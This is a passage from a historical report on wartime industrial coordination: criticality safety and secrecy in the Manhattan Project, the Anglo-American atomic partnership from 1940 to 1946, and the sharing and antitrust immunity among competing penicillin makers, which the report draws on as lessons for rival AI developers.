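In his account, the trouble began when the Oak Ridge staff kept getting the uranium-235 content of their samples wrong, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on visiting the plant to find out why. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually let him go. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified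 it. When they said yes, he asked whether it might explode, a danger that evidently had not occurred to them.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much purified material, but it did not know how water affects a chain reaction. The hydrogen in water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Uranium dissolved in water can therefore start a chain reaction with far less material than a bomb needs. Feynman put the amount at a hundredth. Modern figures are close to that, at about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal and less than 1 kilogram in the most dangerous kind of solution. Such an accident would release a burst of radiation that could kill the people nearby, but it would not resemble an atomic bomb, although Feynman spoke of the plant blowing up.

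J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where the uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely accumulate in one place, with Robert Christy's group working on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder. Christy then caught pneumonia, so Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room but missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. Workers could reduce the danger simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and by keeping the boxes further apart.

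A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff the rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. For example, someone who knows only how far apart to keep the boxes in a room may not think of the boxes on the other side of the wall. Oppenheimer had told Feynman to say, if he met resistance, that "Los Alamos cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant" unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. After the briefing, staff at Oak Ridge formed small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed a new plant so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up.

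The background to this story is better documented than its details. The Manhattan District confirms in its safety history that secrecy stopped staff from circulating information on special hazards, and K-25 set up a formal study of accidental chain reactions in 1945. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* adds that Y-12 stored its enriched solution in drums of 300 to 3,000 gallons, but Explore Oak Ridge is a tourism website, and its account is partly based on a biography of Feynman. Segrè's question about the bottle, Oppenheimer's sentence and the colonel's five minutes all come from Feynman's memoir, and Feynman liked to tell a good story. Even if the conversation was less dramatic than he describes, the physics is sound, and workers who had never heard of slow neutrons could not have recognised the danger.

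Feynman also thought that compartmentalisation slowed the work. At Los Alamos he took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, and they then solved nine problems in three months. The group had changed leaders at the same time, so learning the purpose of the work may explain only part of the improvement. But the example suggests that secrecy sometimes slowed work the Army wanted done quickly.

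### Extra fuel tubes at Hanford

At Hanford, production faced a hazard that nobody had fully anticipated. The first large reactor there, the B Reactor, was a block of graphite with horizontal tubes that held uranium fuel and carried cooling water. Eugene Wigner's group in Chicago had designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes, but DuPont built it with 2,004. Some scientists complained of the company's "excessive caution", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

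The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 26 September 1944. After operators raised the power, it fell for no obvious reason until the reactor shut down. Some hours later the reaction restarted, and the cycle repeated. Crawford Greenewalt, who handled DuPont's relations with the Chicago scientists, plotted the decline and concluded that something radioactive must be decaying. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* recounts that the physicist John Wheeler worked out what it was. Splitting uranium produces radioactive iodine, which turns into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons very strongly, and as it built up, it absorbed the neutrons that the chain reaction needed. After the reactor shut down, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume.

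Fermi calculated that a more reactive core could overcome the xenon, and DuPont could provide one by loading fuel into the additional tubes. If DuPont had built only 1,500 tubes, it would have needed another way to increase the reaction, perhaps by rebuilding part of the reactor. The reactor discharged its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944.

Several people have claimed credit for this margin or given it to others. One letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-up* credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team, and criticizes historians for neglecting the company's engineers. In another letter under the same title, a colleague of Wigner's explains that the Chicago group chose 1,500 tubes because Compton had limited it to 200 tons of uranium, which was very scarce in early 1942. More was available by the time DuPont joined. He had heard that Fermi first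 suggested a larger reactor and that the DuPont engineer George Graves decided to build it, even though it exceeded Compton's limit by about 50 tons.

Another DuPont engineer, Dale Babcock, gives a more specific reason for the change in a recollection on the Nuclear Museum's site. He and Graves warned their manufacturing director that the reactor would probably not reach its planned power of 250 megawatts, and proposed 2,004 tubes. They were nearly too late, because the shielding blocks through which the fuel had to pass were ready to ship. If these letters and recollections are right, the smaller design partly reflected a shortage of uranium, and a physicist may have been the first to propose enlarging it, which doesn't fit the popular story of cautious engineers and overconfident physicists.

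Whoever deserves credit for the margin, DuPont could afford it because the Army repaid the cost of the tubes and DuPont lost no sales while it changed the design. The Army wanted plutonium quickly, but it accepted a short delay for a reactor that was more likely to work. Because the margin protected output, which the Army had a strong interest in paying for, it is weaker evidence that the Army would have accepted a similar delay to protect people living nearby.

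### Deaths at Los Alamos and fallout beyond the fences

Los Alamos was outside the District's safety programme and answered directly to Groves's office in Washington. On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide blocks around a ball of plutonium. He was working at night with only a guard in the room. The blocks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, so each one brought it closer to a chain reaction. He dropped a block onto the assembly, setting off a brief chain reaction, and the radiation killed him 25 days later.

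On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment to colleagues with the same ball of plutonium. He was lowering half a beryllium shell over it, using a screwdriver to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped, the gap closed, and Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos then had its staff run such experiments by remote control instead of by hand.

These deaths are a reason not to rely too heavily on Feynman's argument about understanding. Slotin knew the danger better than almost anyone, having guided experiments earlier that year for the Oak Ridge study of accidental chain reactions. He had no rule that someone else could enforce and no device to keep the shell apart when his hand slipped. The war had been over for nine months, so military urgency cannot explain why the laboratory still allowed the method.

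Other people knew much less about the risks they faced. Small companies that shaped uranium metal for the project depended entirely on the Chicago laboratory and DuPont to monitor the hazards. At Hanford, the plants that separated plutonium from used fuel released radioactive iodine into the air. The main form of this iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing the fuel for 24 more days would have cut it to an eighth, but would have delayed the plutonium. Most people living downwind did not learn how much Hanford had released until the Energy Department published its records in 1986. The Army also did not warn New Mexico ranchers before fallout from its first bomb test, in July 1945, reached their land.

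Project officials took radiation seriously enough to create a medical section to study its effects on workers and to use radiation counters in the plants, as the Nuclear Museum's *Safety* (2014) describes. But the section's doctors worked for the same project that needed the plutonium, and no outside authority could inspect the plants, inform people living nearby about the risks or order a reactor to be shut down.

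### The contractors after the war

DuPont kept its promise to leave Hanford. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find another operator, and it refused to stay beyond October 1946, even after the Secretary of War appealed to Carpenter. General Electric replaced it. The government kept the plants, the patents and the power to choose the operator, so DuPont's departure did not lead to competition between private makers of plutonium.

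In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had replaced the Manhattan District, asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, demanded full responsibility for design, construction and initial operation, and a letter from President Harry Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security. DuPont again took a fee of one dollar and operated the site until 1989.

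The arrangement outlasted the war because the government remained the only customer. No contractor could gain by being less careful than another, so safety depended on what the government wanted. The Army readily paid for spare fuel tubes and lifelines, which helped the work. When safety required telling more people about the bomb or delaying plutonium deliveries, the decision fell to officers whose first duty was to finish the weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the same conflict because it made nuclear materials and oversaw the safety of its own plants.

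## The American and British atomic partnership, 1940 to 1946

The Manhattan Project's contractors had a single customer who could settle their disputes, but no authority stood above the American and British governments. Both wanted a bomb before Germany had one, but each suspected the other of planning for its own advantage after the war. Britain led the research in 1940 and 1941, and its officials showed little interest when Roosevelt offered a joint project. By the end of 1942 the Americans were well ahead and decided to restrict what they shared. Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill restored part of the exchange in a secret agreement at Quebec in August 1943, but Congress passed a law in 1946 that ended the exchange.

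### Britain's early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, estimated that a bomb would need about one kilogram of pure uranium-235, not the tons that physicists had assumed (Lee, *Crucial?*, 2022). Their figure was far too low, but a large factory could produce even the true amount. A British government committee codenamed MAUD concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though very expensive.

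American research was slower than British research and concentrated more on nuclear power. The British sent over their results and got little back. Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, locked the British reports in a safe without showing them to the full committee. Mark Oliphant, who headed the Birmingham physics department, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Americans were ignoring the reports. That October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill did not answer until December, and the two programmes stayed separate.

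The historian Andrew Brown thinks the British felt ahead in the science and were too proud of their empire to see how little they could afford. They also doubted American security, although a Soviet spy, John Cairncross, had already given Moscow the MAUD report. And they worried that the United States might withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. These concerns were reasonable, but Britain never again had so much to bargain with. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should seek a merger while it still had something to contribute. By then Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his deputy James Conant had decided they no longer needed British help.

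### Sharing only what Britain could use in the war

In December 1942 a committee under Bush considered ending all exchange, sharing everything, or giving each side only the information it could use during the war. It recommended the third. The National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) gives the reasons. The British had said they would not build production plants during the war, so American plant designs could not help them fight Germany. Limiting the exchange would also mean that fewer people knew the secrets. The committee expected that losing British help would slow the American work only slightly. Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water and uranium ore. The committee thought losing the heavy water would delay the project without crippling it, but it was less sure about the ore.

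Roosevelt approved the restrictions that month. They applied the same test to both countries, but only the United States was building plants, so Britain lost most of the information it wanted. The British stopped sending scientists to America in retaliation, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything. Work suffered on both sides, most of all at a British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal that was designing reactors.

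British officials estimated that building their own bomb would require about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. A gas diffusion plant alone might cost £50 million to build, and the whole effort would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. The officials unanimously advised approaching the Americans again first.

On 16 February 1943, Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, that the American War Department wanted to hear about British experiments while refusing to say anything about its own (Churchill 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). Hopkins asked for details, and Churchill sent three more messages by 20 March, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of papers*. In April, Hopkins told Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, that he would send a full reply by the following Monday (Hopkins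 1943, *The President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins) to the British Foreign Secretary (Eden)*), but he apparently never sent it.

### The quarrel over post-war industry

American officials suspected that Britain wanted their research in order to build a profitable nuclear industry after the war. Wallace Akers, who directed the British project, codenamed Tube Alloys, came from Imperial Chemical Industries, a large chemical company, and had brought colleagues with him. Bush's committee had just reported that nuclear power could change economic relations throughout the world. Bush told Hopkins that information should go to people who "need it and can use it now", not to those who wanted it for use after the war (International Churchill Society, 2013).

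The British had a similar suspicion. Hopkins told Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, that some American officials expected to return to big companies after the war and were eager to keep control of the commercial uses of atomic energy. The government held the patents, but American industry as a whole would still have a long lead.

On 25 May 1943 Bush met Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, at the White House. Cherwell said Britain wanted nuclear weapons after the war and was not interested in commerce. If he was telling the truth, the Americans were right that Britain was thinking about the post-war years but wrong about what it wanted. Cherwell had an obvious reason to play down commerce, though Britain's later decision to build a bomb at great expense supports his claim.

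Roosevelt promised Churchill during the same visit that he would restore the exchange, but he did not tell his own officials. The Office of the Historian's *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m* notes that Roosevelt apparently learned what Bush and Cherwell had said only on 24 June, when he saw Bush. Even then he did not mention his promise. On 20 July he wrote to Bush ordering a full exchange, but Bush was in London and did not see the letter for ten days. On 22 July, Bush and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, met Churchill in Downing Street without knowing that Roosevelt had already ordered the exchange. Churchill gave up any interest in commercial uses, and Bush proposed five points that became the basis of an agreement.

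By this time the Americans also had practical reasons to settle. Bush and Conant had decided in March that James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and one or two other British scientists would be useful enough to justify showing them the bomb design. Kellogg wanted British comments on its diffusion plant. Churchill warned Bush that Germany or Russia might get the weapon first if Britain and the United States did not work together, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

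### The five clauses of the Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement on 19 August 1943. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) has five clauses.

The two countries first promised never to use the bomb against each other. War between them was very unlikely, but Britain was about to help build a weapon that the United States would control, and the promise gave Britain at least a formal assurance.

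They also agreed not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. This addressed Britain's fear of having no say over a weapon it had helped to create. The clause applied to both countries, but only the United States would have bombs in the near future, so in practice it gave Britain a veto. Stimson was uneasy about it. On 4 July 1945 Britain consented to using the bomb against Japan, but this was not a hard test of the clause because Britain was also at war with Japan.

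The agreement barred each side from telling third parties about the project without the other's consent. Churchill wanted to keep the secret from the Soviet Union, and the Americans did not want British officials sharing it with other allies. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents. They objected, and Britain broke its promise to France. The clause could not stop spies, and a Soviet agent in Britain reportedly sent Moscow details of the agreement on 4 September 1943, 16 days after Roosevelt and Churchill signed it.

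The commercial clause addressed the suspicion about Imperial Chemical Industries. Churchill disclaimed any interest in industrial or commercial advantages beyond what the American president considered fair. The stated reason was that the United States was paying for most of the production. This was the most one-sided clause, and it set no limit on what a future president might consider fair.

The last clause was a response to Britain's fear that American officials would cut it off again. It created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, to agree on the work in each country, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. Its members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. For everyone else, the new rules were closer to the old ones than Churchill's hopes for a full exchange might suggest:

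| Field | American policy, December 1942 | Quebec Agreement, August 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Shared on gas diffusion, plutonium and heavy water | Shared between people working on the same part of the field |
| Plant design and operation | Shared on gas diffusion only | Shared where the committee agreed that it would speed up the bomb |
| Bomb design | Not shared | No separate rule |

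Under the new rules, a British scientist still had to be working on a subject to learn about it. Britain had no large plants, so to get information it had to send scientists to work for the Americans.

### British scientists under Groves

General Groves controlled how the agreement worked in practice. His biographer Robert Norris, in a comment on *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), says nobody could have been better suited to limiting British participation. Chadwick, Peierls, Oliphant and another scientist reached America on the day of the signing, found nobody was allowed to talk to them, and went home. The detailed rules took effect only in December. The committee met only eight times in two years. The Americans kept Akers off its technical subcommittee because of his company, and Chadwick took the seat instead.

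British scientists then joined the work on gas diffusion in New York and electromagnetic separation at Berkeley. Four British scientists became group leaders at Los Alamos. The Montreal laboratory got American heavy water and data from research reactors, but no information about the Hanford reactors or the chemistry of plutonium. Chadwick tried to meet every request Groves made and gave up any hope of a separate British project during the war.

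The extent of the British contribution is still disputed. Lee quotes the Manhattan Project's official history, which called the British work "in no sense vital", and adds that few of the British scientists at Los Alamos would have agreed. She finds that British accounts of such joint efforts tend to exaggerate Britain's role, while American accounts tend to understate it. The scientists returned home with knowledge that the Americans could not take back. It later helped Britain build its own bomb, although it had gaps in subjects the Americans had withheld, such as plutonium metallurgy.

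### Promises Congress had not seen

The Quebec Agreement included little about what would happen after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, promising full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt did not show the note to Bush, who learned only that the two leaders had been discussing post-war relations. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944), Bush wrote that he was alarmed that they had done so without American advisers.

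Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Churchill lost office in July. Someone had misfiled the American copy of the Hyde Park note, apparently thinking "Tube Alloys" referred to naval equipment. The British supplied a photocopy, but Groves questioned whether it was genuine.

Their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a new memorandum with the Canadian prime minister in November 1945. It called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the two governments soon disagreed about what this meant. Britain planned to build large reactors to produce plutonium and wanted American designs. American officials worried about putting such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter required members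 to register new agreements, which might make this one public while the UN was discussing international control of atomic energy.

Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to American help. Truman replied that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and that he would not have signed a promise to help build a plutonium plant. Both men could find support in the documents. A longer paper, which Groves and Anderson had signed at the same time, used the same phrase but applied it only to basic scientific research.

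Congress ended the argument with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created a category of "restricted data" that covered most information about nuclear weapons and materials, and barred the government from sharing it even with allies. British scientists lost access to papers they had written a few days earlier. Members of Congress had voted without knowing of the promises made at Quebec and Hyde Park. The conviction of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while at the Montreal laboratory, had also made sharing secrets with Britain politically difficult.

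Congress would probably not have protected the partnership if it had known about it. When Truman's officials told a congressional committee about the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over American bombs and wanted it removed. Telling Congress in 1943 might only have ended the agreement sooner, but Britain would then have known how little it could rely on a president's promise. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists the agreement as a treaty in force from the day of signature, but the US Senate never had a chance to ratify it.

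### What held the partnership together

During the war, both governments wanted an atomic bomb quickly. The agreement did not require either to slow down, so neither could gain by racing ahead while the other held back. The Americans wanted certain British scientists, and Britain could not afford to build its own bomb in time. British scientists working in American laboratories could also see firsthand some of what the Americans knew.

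The partnership's weakness was that Britain sent its best scientists and put off its own project during the war, while much of what it hoped to get in return would come later. Once Japan had surrendered, the Americans had already benefited from that help and had little to lose by refusing to give more. The Combined Policy Committee could discuss the dispute, but it answered to both governments and could not overrule either.

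Cooperation lasted longer on uranium ore, which both countries still needed. They had been buying it through a joint agency since 1944. In July 1946 they agreed to divide new supplies equally, so Britain built up more ore than it could use while the American programme ran short. The Americans reopened negotiations in late 1947 largely to get more ore. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States received most of the available ore, Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb, and the two countries resumed exchanging information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson acknowledges that Britain wanted more than it got.

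Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946 that Britain needed its own bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". A small group of ministers approved the project in January 1947, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. It then developed a hydrogen bomb and tested it successfully in late 1957 and early 1958. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that restored cooperation on nuclear weapons. By then Britain had its own weapons research to exchange, and the Americans had much less to gain by excluding it.

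## Penicillin production by competing drug companies

Penicillin is a drug, made by a mould, that kills bacteria. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in London in 1928, and by 1941 a team at Oxford under Howard Florey had purified enough penicillin to show it could cure dangerous infections. British companies were too stretched by the war to make it in quantity, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States in the summer of 1941. By 1944 about twenty American companies were making penicillin with shared strains and methods.

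The penicillin companies are a closer parallel to rival AI developers than the Manhattan Project's contractors, who each did a different job for one customer. The penicillin companies all made the same product and expected to compete to sell it after the war. As with the Manhattan Project, though, the purpose of coordination was to increase production quickly.

### Why the companies hesitated

The mould yielded very little penicillin. In 1941 a millilitre of the raw liquid contained about 4 units (a measure of the drug's strength against bacteria), according to Sampat (2015) in *Intellectual Property Rights and Pharmaceuticals*. One seriously ill patient could easily need a million units, which would have taken 250 litres of liquid even with no losses in purification. The mould also grew on the surface of the liquid, so producers needed thousands of flasks or milk bottles every day, according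 to MIT Technology Review.

A company that solved these problems might not profit from doing so. *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren't a barrier to scaling-up* (Garrison, 2021) explains that Oxford had chosen not to patent penicillin, so nobody could buy exclusive rights to the drug itself. But a competitor could still patent a better way of making it. Chemists had also recently synthesised the sulfa drugs, an earlier class of antibacterial medicines, and many expected to do the same with penicillin. If they had succeeded, a factory built to produce penicillin from mould would have become worthless.

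Sharing the risk with competitors was legally dangerous. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division from 1938 to 1943, took on many industries, including some that he accused of hurting the war effort by making deals with foreign cartels that restricted technology (Graham, *The Unintended and Enduring Consequences of Antitrust Enforcement on Knowledge-Dependent Companies, 1938-1982*). Merck had reason to be careful. The government sued it over its arrangements with its former German parent, which sold Merck's products in most of the world, and the case ended in a consent decree in 1945 (Department of Justice court papers, 2011).

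Pfizer already made citric acid by fermenting a different mould. Bio Based Press' *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 22. ‘America First’* reports that the company feared penicillin mould would get into that profitable operation.

### The meetings of 1941 and the Merck and Squibb agreement

Vannevar Bush's wartime research office had a medical committee, chaired by the pharmacologist Alfred Newton Richards. In October 1941 Bush and Richards met representatives of Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle about penicillin but got no firm commitment. They tried again in December, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Robert Coghill, from a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, reported that his colleagues had raised the yield more than tenfold by growing the mould in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch. George Merck, who had been pessimistic, said the industry could make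 the drug if company laboratories confirmed the result.

Each company agreed to continue its own research and report to Richards's committee, which could pass results to the others only with that company's permission. Merck and Squibb went further and partnered on penicillin in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them in September. Supplies were still tiny in March 1942, when doctors in Connecticut used about half of the country's penicillin on one patient, who recovered.

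### The certificate of antitrust immunity

Bio Based Press suggests that government assurances about antitrust law made these agreements possible, but Congress created the main legal protection only in June 1942, four months after Merck and Squibb had begun working together. U.S. Congress (1942) put it in the last section of the Small Business Mobilization Act, which otherwise dealt mainly with helping small manufacturers get war contracts. The section gave the power to the chairman of the War Production Board, the agency that directed American industry during the war. It worked in four steps:

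1. The chairman asked companies in writing to do something, or approved in writing something they had proposed.
2. He consulted the Attorney General, who had no veto.
3. He certified to the Attorney General that the conduct was "requisite to the prosecution of the war".
4. Nobody could then prosecute or sue the companies over that conduct under the federal antitrust laws or the Federal Trade Commission Act.

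The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but the companies kept their protection for what they had already done. The Attorney General had to publish every certificate and report to Congress at least every 120 days. He could withhold the details of the underlying plan from publication, so the public might learn of an agreement but not its terms.

The certificate could cover an "omission" as well as an act, so in principle the chairman could have protected an agreement to stop making something, but only if the war required it. Antitrust law treats this kind of agreement most harshly. The section did not mention safety. Congress repealed the section in July 1947, according to the United States Code's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012), and later put a similar protection into the Defense Production Act.

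The penicillin producers seem to have relied little on antitrust immunity. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, notes that historians disagree about when they received it. The Federal Trade Commission, in a 1958 report on the antibiotics industry, dated it to 7 December 1943, when Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, signed a proposal for collaboration between certain companies and the government. William Helfand and colleagues gave the date as 21 June 1944, but added that antitrust law had never really threatened the penicillin projects.

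On either account, Merck and Squibb had cooperated for nearly two years before they were fully protected. If the later date is right, the protection came two weeks after the Normandy landings, when the industry was already producing penicillin on a large scale. It is also unclear whether Nelson's signature in December 1943 amounted to a certificate under the 1942 Act. Swann presumes only that it made the board take responsibility for any prosecution.

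Immunity may have mattered more for wider cooperation later. In October 1943 several companies wrote to Richards with their terms for joining a government programme to synthesise penicillin, and the contracts he offered them that December closely matched those terms. By then the companies had bargaining power, and legal protection was something the government could easily give. Suing companies for making medicine for wounded soldiers would have been awkward for a prosecutor, and the early agreements suggest that companies will sometimes accept legal risk if they expect the government to approve of their work.

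### What the companies shared and what they kept back

Some of the most valuable shared knowledge came from public laboratories. The Peoria researchers developed "deep" fermentation, in which the mould grows throughout a tank of liquid, so companies could replace their milk bottles with tanks that held thousands of litres. The laboratory also tested moulds from kitchens, cheese factories and soil that Army pilots had collected around the world, and found the best one on a cantaloupe in a Peoria market. Other researchers exposed its descendants to X-rays and ultraviolet light to find mutants that yielded more. The government reportedly had a policy of licensing its patented methods free to any company that asked.

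The board passed this knowledge to all the producers and wanted them to share their own discoveries too. Albert Elder, who ran its penicillin programme, thought a single company might find an improvement so large that using it in every factory would quickly meet the whole demand. Garrison writes that the board "asked" the companies to share. Sampat says the government forced them to, and that some of the technology was patented. Both rely on the historian Peter Neushul, so they may be describing the same pressure in different words.

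Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reluctant to share everything, although Neushul found that the productive strains and techniques did reach all the companies. A company that learned how to double its yield would lose no sales by telling a competitor as long as the government bought every dose, but after the war the competitor could use the same method to take its customers. The most advanced companies had the most to lose, and the government could not compensate them simply by buying more penicillin during the war.

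The rivalry was probably stronger over synthesis, because one successful chemist could make every company's fermentation tanks obsolete. The British ambassador in Washington warned that a company with the right patent might "levy extortionate tribute" on a drug the whole world needed. Britain and the United States considered putting all penicillin patents into a single trust, but chose a complicated licensing agreement instead. It would give both governments and Merck free use of all the relevant patents for any purpose, and give narrower rights to companies that had contributed less.

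The companies also shared more within small groups than across the industry. A file in Wellcome Collection's *Anglo-American Agreement* contains a contract form for American companies other than Squibb, Merck and Pfizer, which suggests that those three had separate terms. Abbott, Lilly, Parke-Davis and Upjohn formed a second group. They jointly summarized their work in December 1943 and met in Chicago the following September, according to records in the Science History Institute's *Meeting Held in Chicago, September 20, 1944, on Penicillin and Its Synthesis* (1944).

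Officials tried to replace private exchanges with a central one. Under a proposal in Wellcome Collection's *MRC/IC(P)/TRC Collaboration* (1943), Merck, Squibb and a group of British companies would share information on synthesis only through Britain's Medical Research Council, which would pass it only to chemists who had accepted the scheme. Breit's committee had handled sensitive uranium papers in much the same way. A company in such a scheme can share a result without trusting each competitor separately, but it still has to trust the others to share their best work.

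Chemists synthesised only very small amounts of penicillin during the war, so the companies never used the patent agreement. Nobody found out whether a company that discovered a cheap synthesis would have kept its promises.

### How the War Production Board controlled supplies

By 1943 the armed forces wanted far more penicillin than the industry could make. The Army's Surgeon General estimated that weekly production could treat only a few hundred cases, and companies sometimes lost whole batches during refining (BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943)). The board obtained a top priority rating for materials to build new plants. It considered 175 possible producers and chose about twenty, looking for experience with penicillin or fermentation, trained staff and suitable facilities. One was Schenley, a whiskey maker experienced in fermentation. Schenley boasted in a wartime advertisement,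 reproduced in the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic*, that the government had chosen it and 20 other firms.

Companies needed the board's support to get scarce steel, pumps and tanks, which gave the board leverage when it asked them for information. The board could also see how well each company was doing because it controlled where the penicillin went, and by December 1943 this control covered the entire supply. The armed forces had first priority, and the board later set up a unit to distribute penicillin to civilians. In December 1944 that unit issued a guide by the physician Chester Keefer on which illnesses to treat and what doses to give (Keefer (1944), in *Penicillin, indications, contra-indications, mode of administration and dosage for penicillin*).

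### Common tests for strength and purity

Early penicillin samples contained more impurities than drug, so buyers could not judge them by weight. Laboratories instead measured how well a sample stopped bacteria from growing. In one common test, a technician put the sample in a small cylinder on a plate covered with bacteria. The penicillin spread outwards and left a clear ring, and the technician compared its width with that of a ring made by a sample of known strength.

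Laboratories could compare the strength of their penicillin only if they used the same reference. In 1943 the Peoria laboratory reported samples as strong as 1,850 units per milligram, and Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain reported 2,000. An international conference in 1944 defined one unit as the activity of 0.6 micrograms of pure crystalline penicillin G, or about 1,670 units per milligram. On that scale the two earlier samples would have been stronger than pure penicillin G. The laboratories may have measured differently or had different kinds of penicillin, since the mould makes several.

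The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested penicillin for the government during the war, and in July 1945 Congress required it to certify every batch before sale. Manufacturers had to show that each batch was strong enough, contained no live microbes, and had no impurities that would poison patients or cause fever. This certification was the closest the penicillin programme came to an agreed safety standard.

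In the earlier example of two developers, one could gain by skipping a test that its rival carried out. Batch testing removed that temptation because companies could not sell untested penicillin. The FDA tested the finished product, so companies did not have to inspect each other's factories or reveal how they made the drug. It also helped that a few standard tests could catch the main dangers. Congress later extended certification to other antibiotics, and the system lasted until the early 1980s, long after the companies had stopped sharing their methods.

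### Output, price and the effect of cooperation

American output rose more than three-hundredfold in two years. The table's last column gives the usual annual figures as the weight of pure penicillin G, at 0.6 micrograms per unit.

| Year | Output in units | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 billion | about 13 kilograms |
| 1944 | 1,663 billion | about 1 tonne |
| 1945 | 6,800 billion | about 4 tonnes |

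According to Garrison, companies were making about 100 billion units of penicillin a month by the Normandy landings in June 1944, and about 650 billion a month by June 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from around $20 in 1943 to well under a dollar in 1946.

Cooperation may not explain all of this, because several other things changed at the same time. Garrison comes close to giving it full credit, but he was writing to persuade drug companies to share their knowledge of Covid-19 vaccines.

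The penicillin yield rose from 4 units per millilitre of liquid in 1941 to 900 in 1944, according to Neushul. Much of this improvement came from government and university research. The government distributed the results to competing companies, which did not have to give up their own secrets to get them.

Government money also helped, though less directly than in the Manhattan Project. Of 19 companies in the Federal Trade Commission's count, 13 paid for their own plants, four had the government pay for everything, and two used both private and government money. Companies that built at their own expense could also get tax relief. Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, lists plants that qualified for rapid depreciation, which let a company deduct the cost of a building from its taxable income over a few years instead of its useful life.

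Guaranteed demand probably did more to persuade companies to build plants. Sampat notes that government purchases, together with subsidies and technical help, made penicillin profitable even though nobody held a patent on it. A company could invest in a large plant without worrying that its competitors would fill the market first.

Some companies were also better at engineering. Swann notes that Pfizer was especially well prepared because it had used fermentation to make citric acid since 1923. In March 1944, Pfizer opened a large deep-tank plant in a former ice factory in Brooklyn. A company without that experience could receive the same mould and instructions and still struggle to keep other microbes out of a large tank.

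Cooperation probably had its greatest effect on speed, by bringing weaker producers up to the level of the stronger ones. If one company had kept the best strain to itself, that company might have grown just as fast, but the roughly twenty factories could not have improved together. Nobody can say how large this effect was, because there was no American penicillin industry without sharing to compare it with. The work on synthesis is a warning against giving cooperation too much credit. It also had government contracts, pooled reports and agreed patent terms, but it produced almost no usable drug because the chemistry was too hard.

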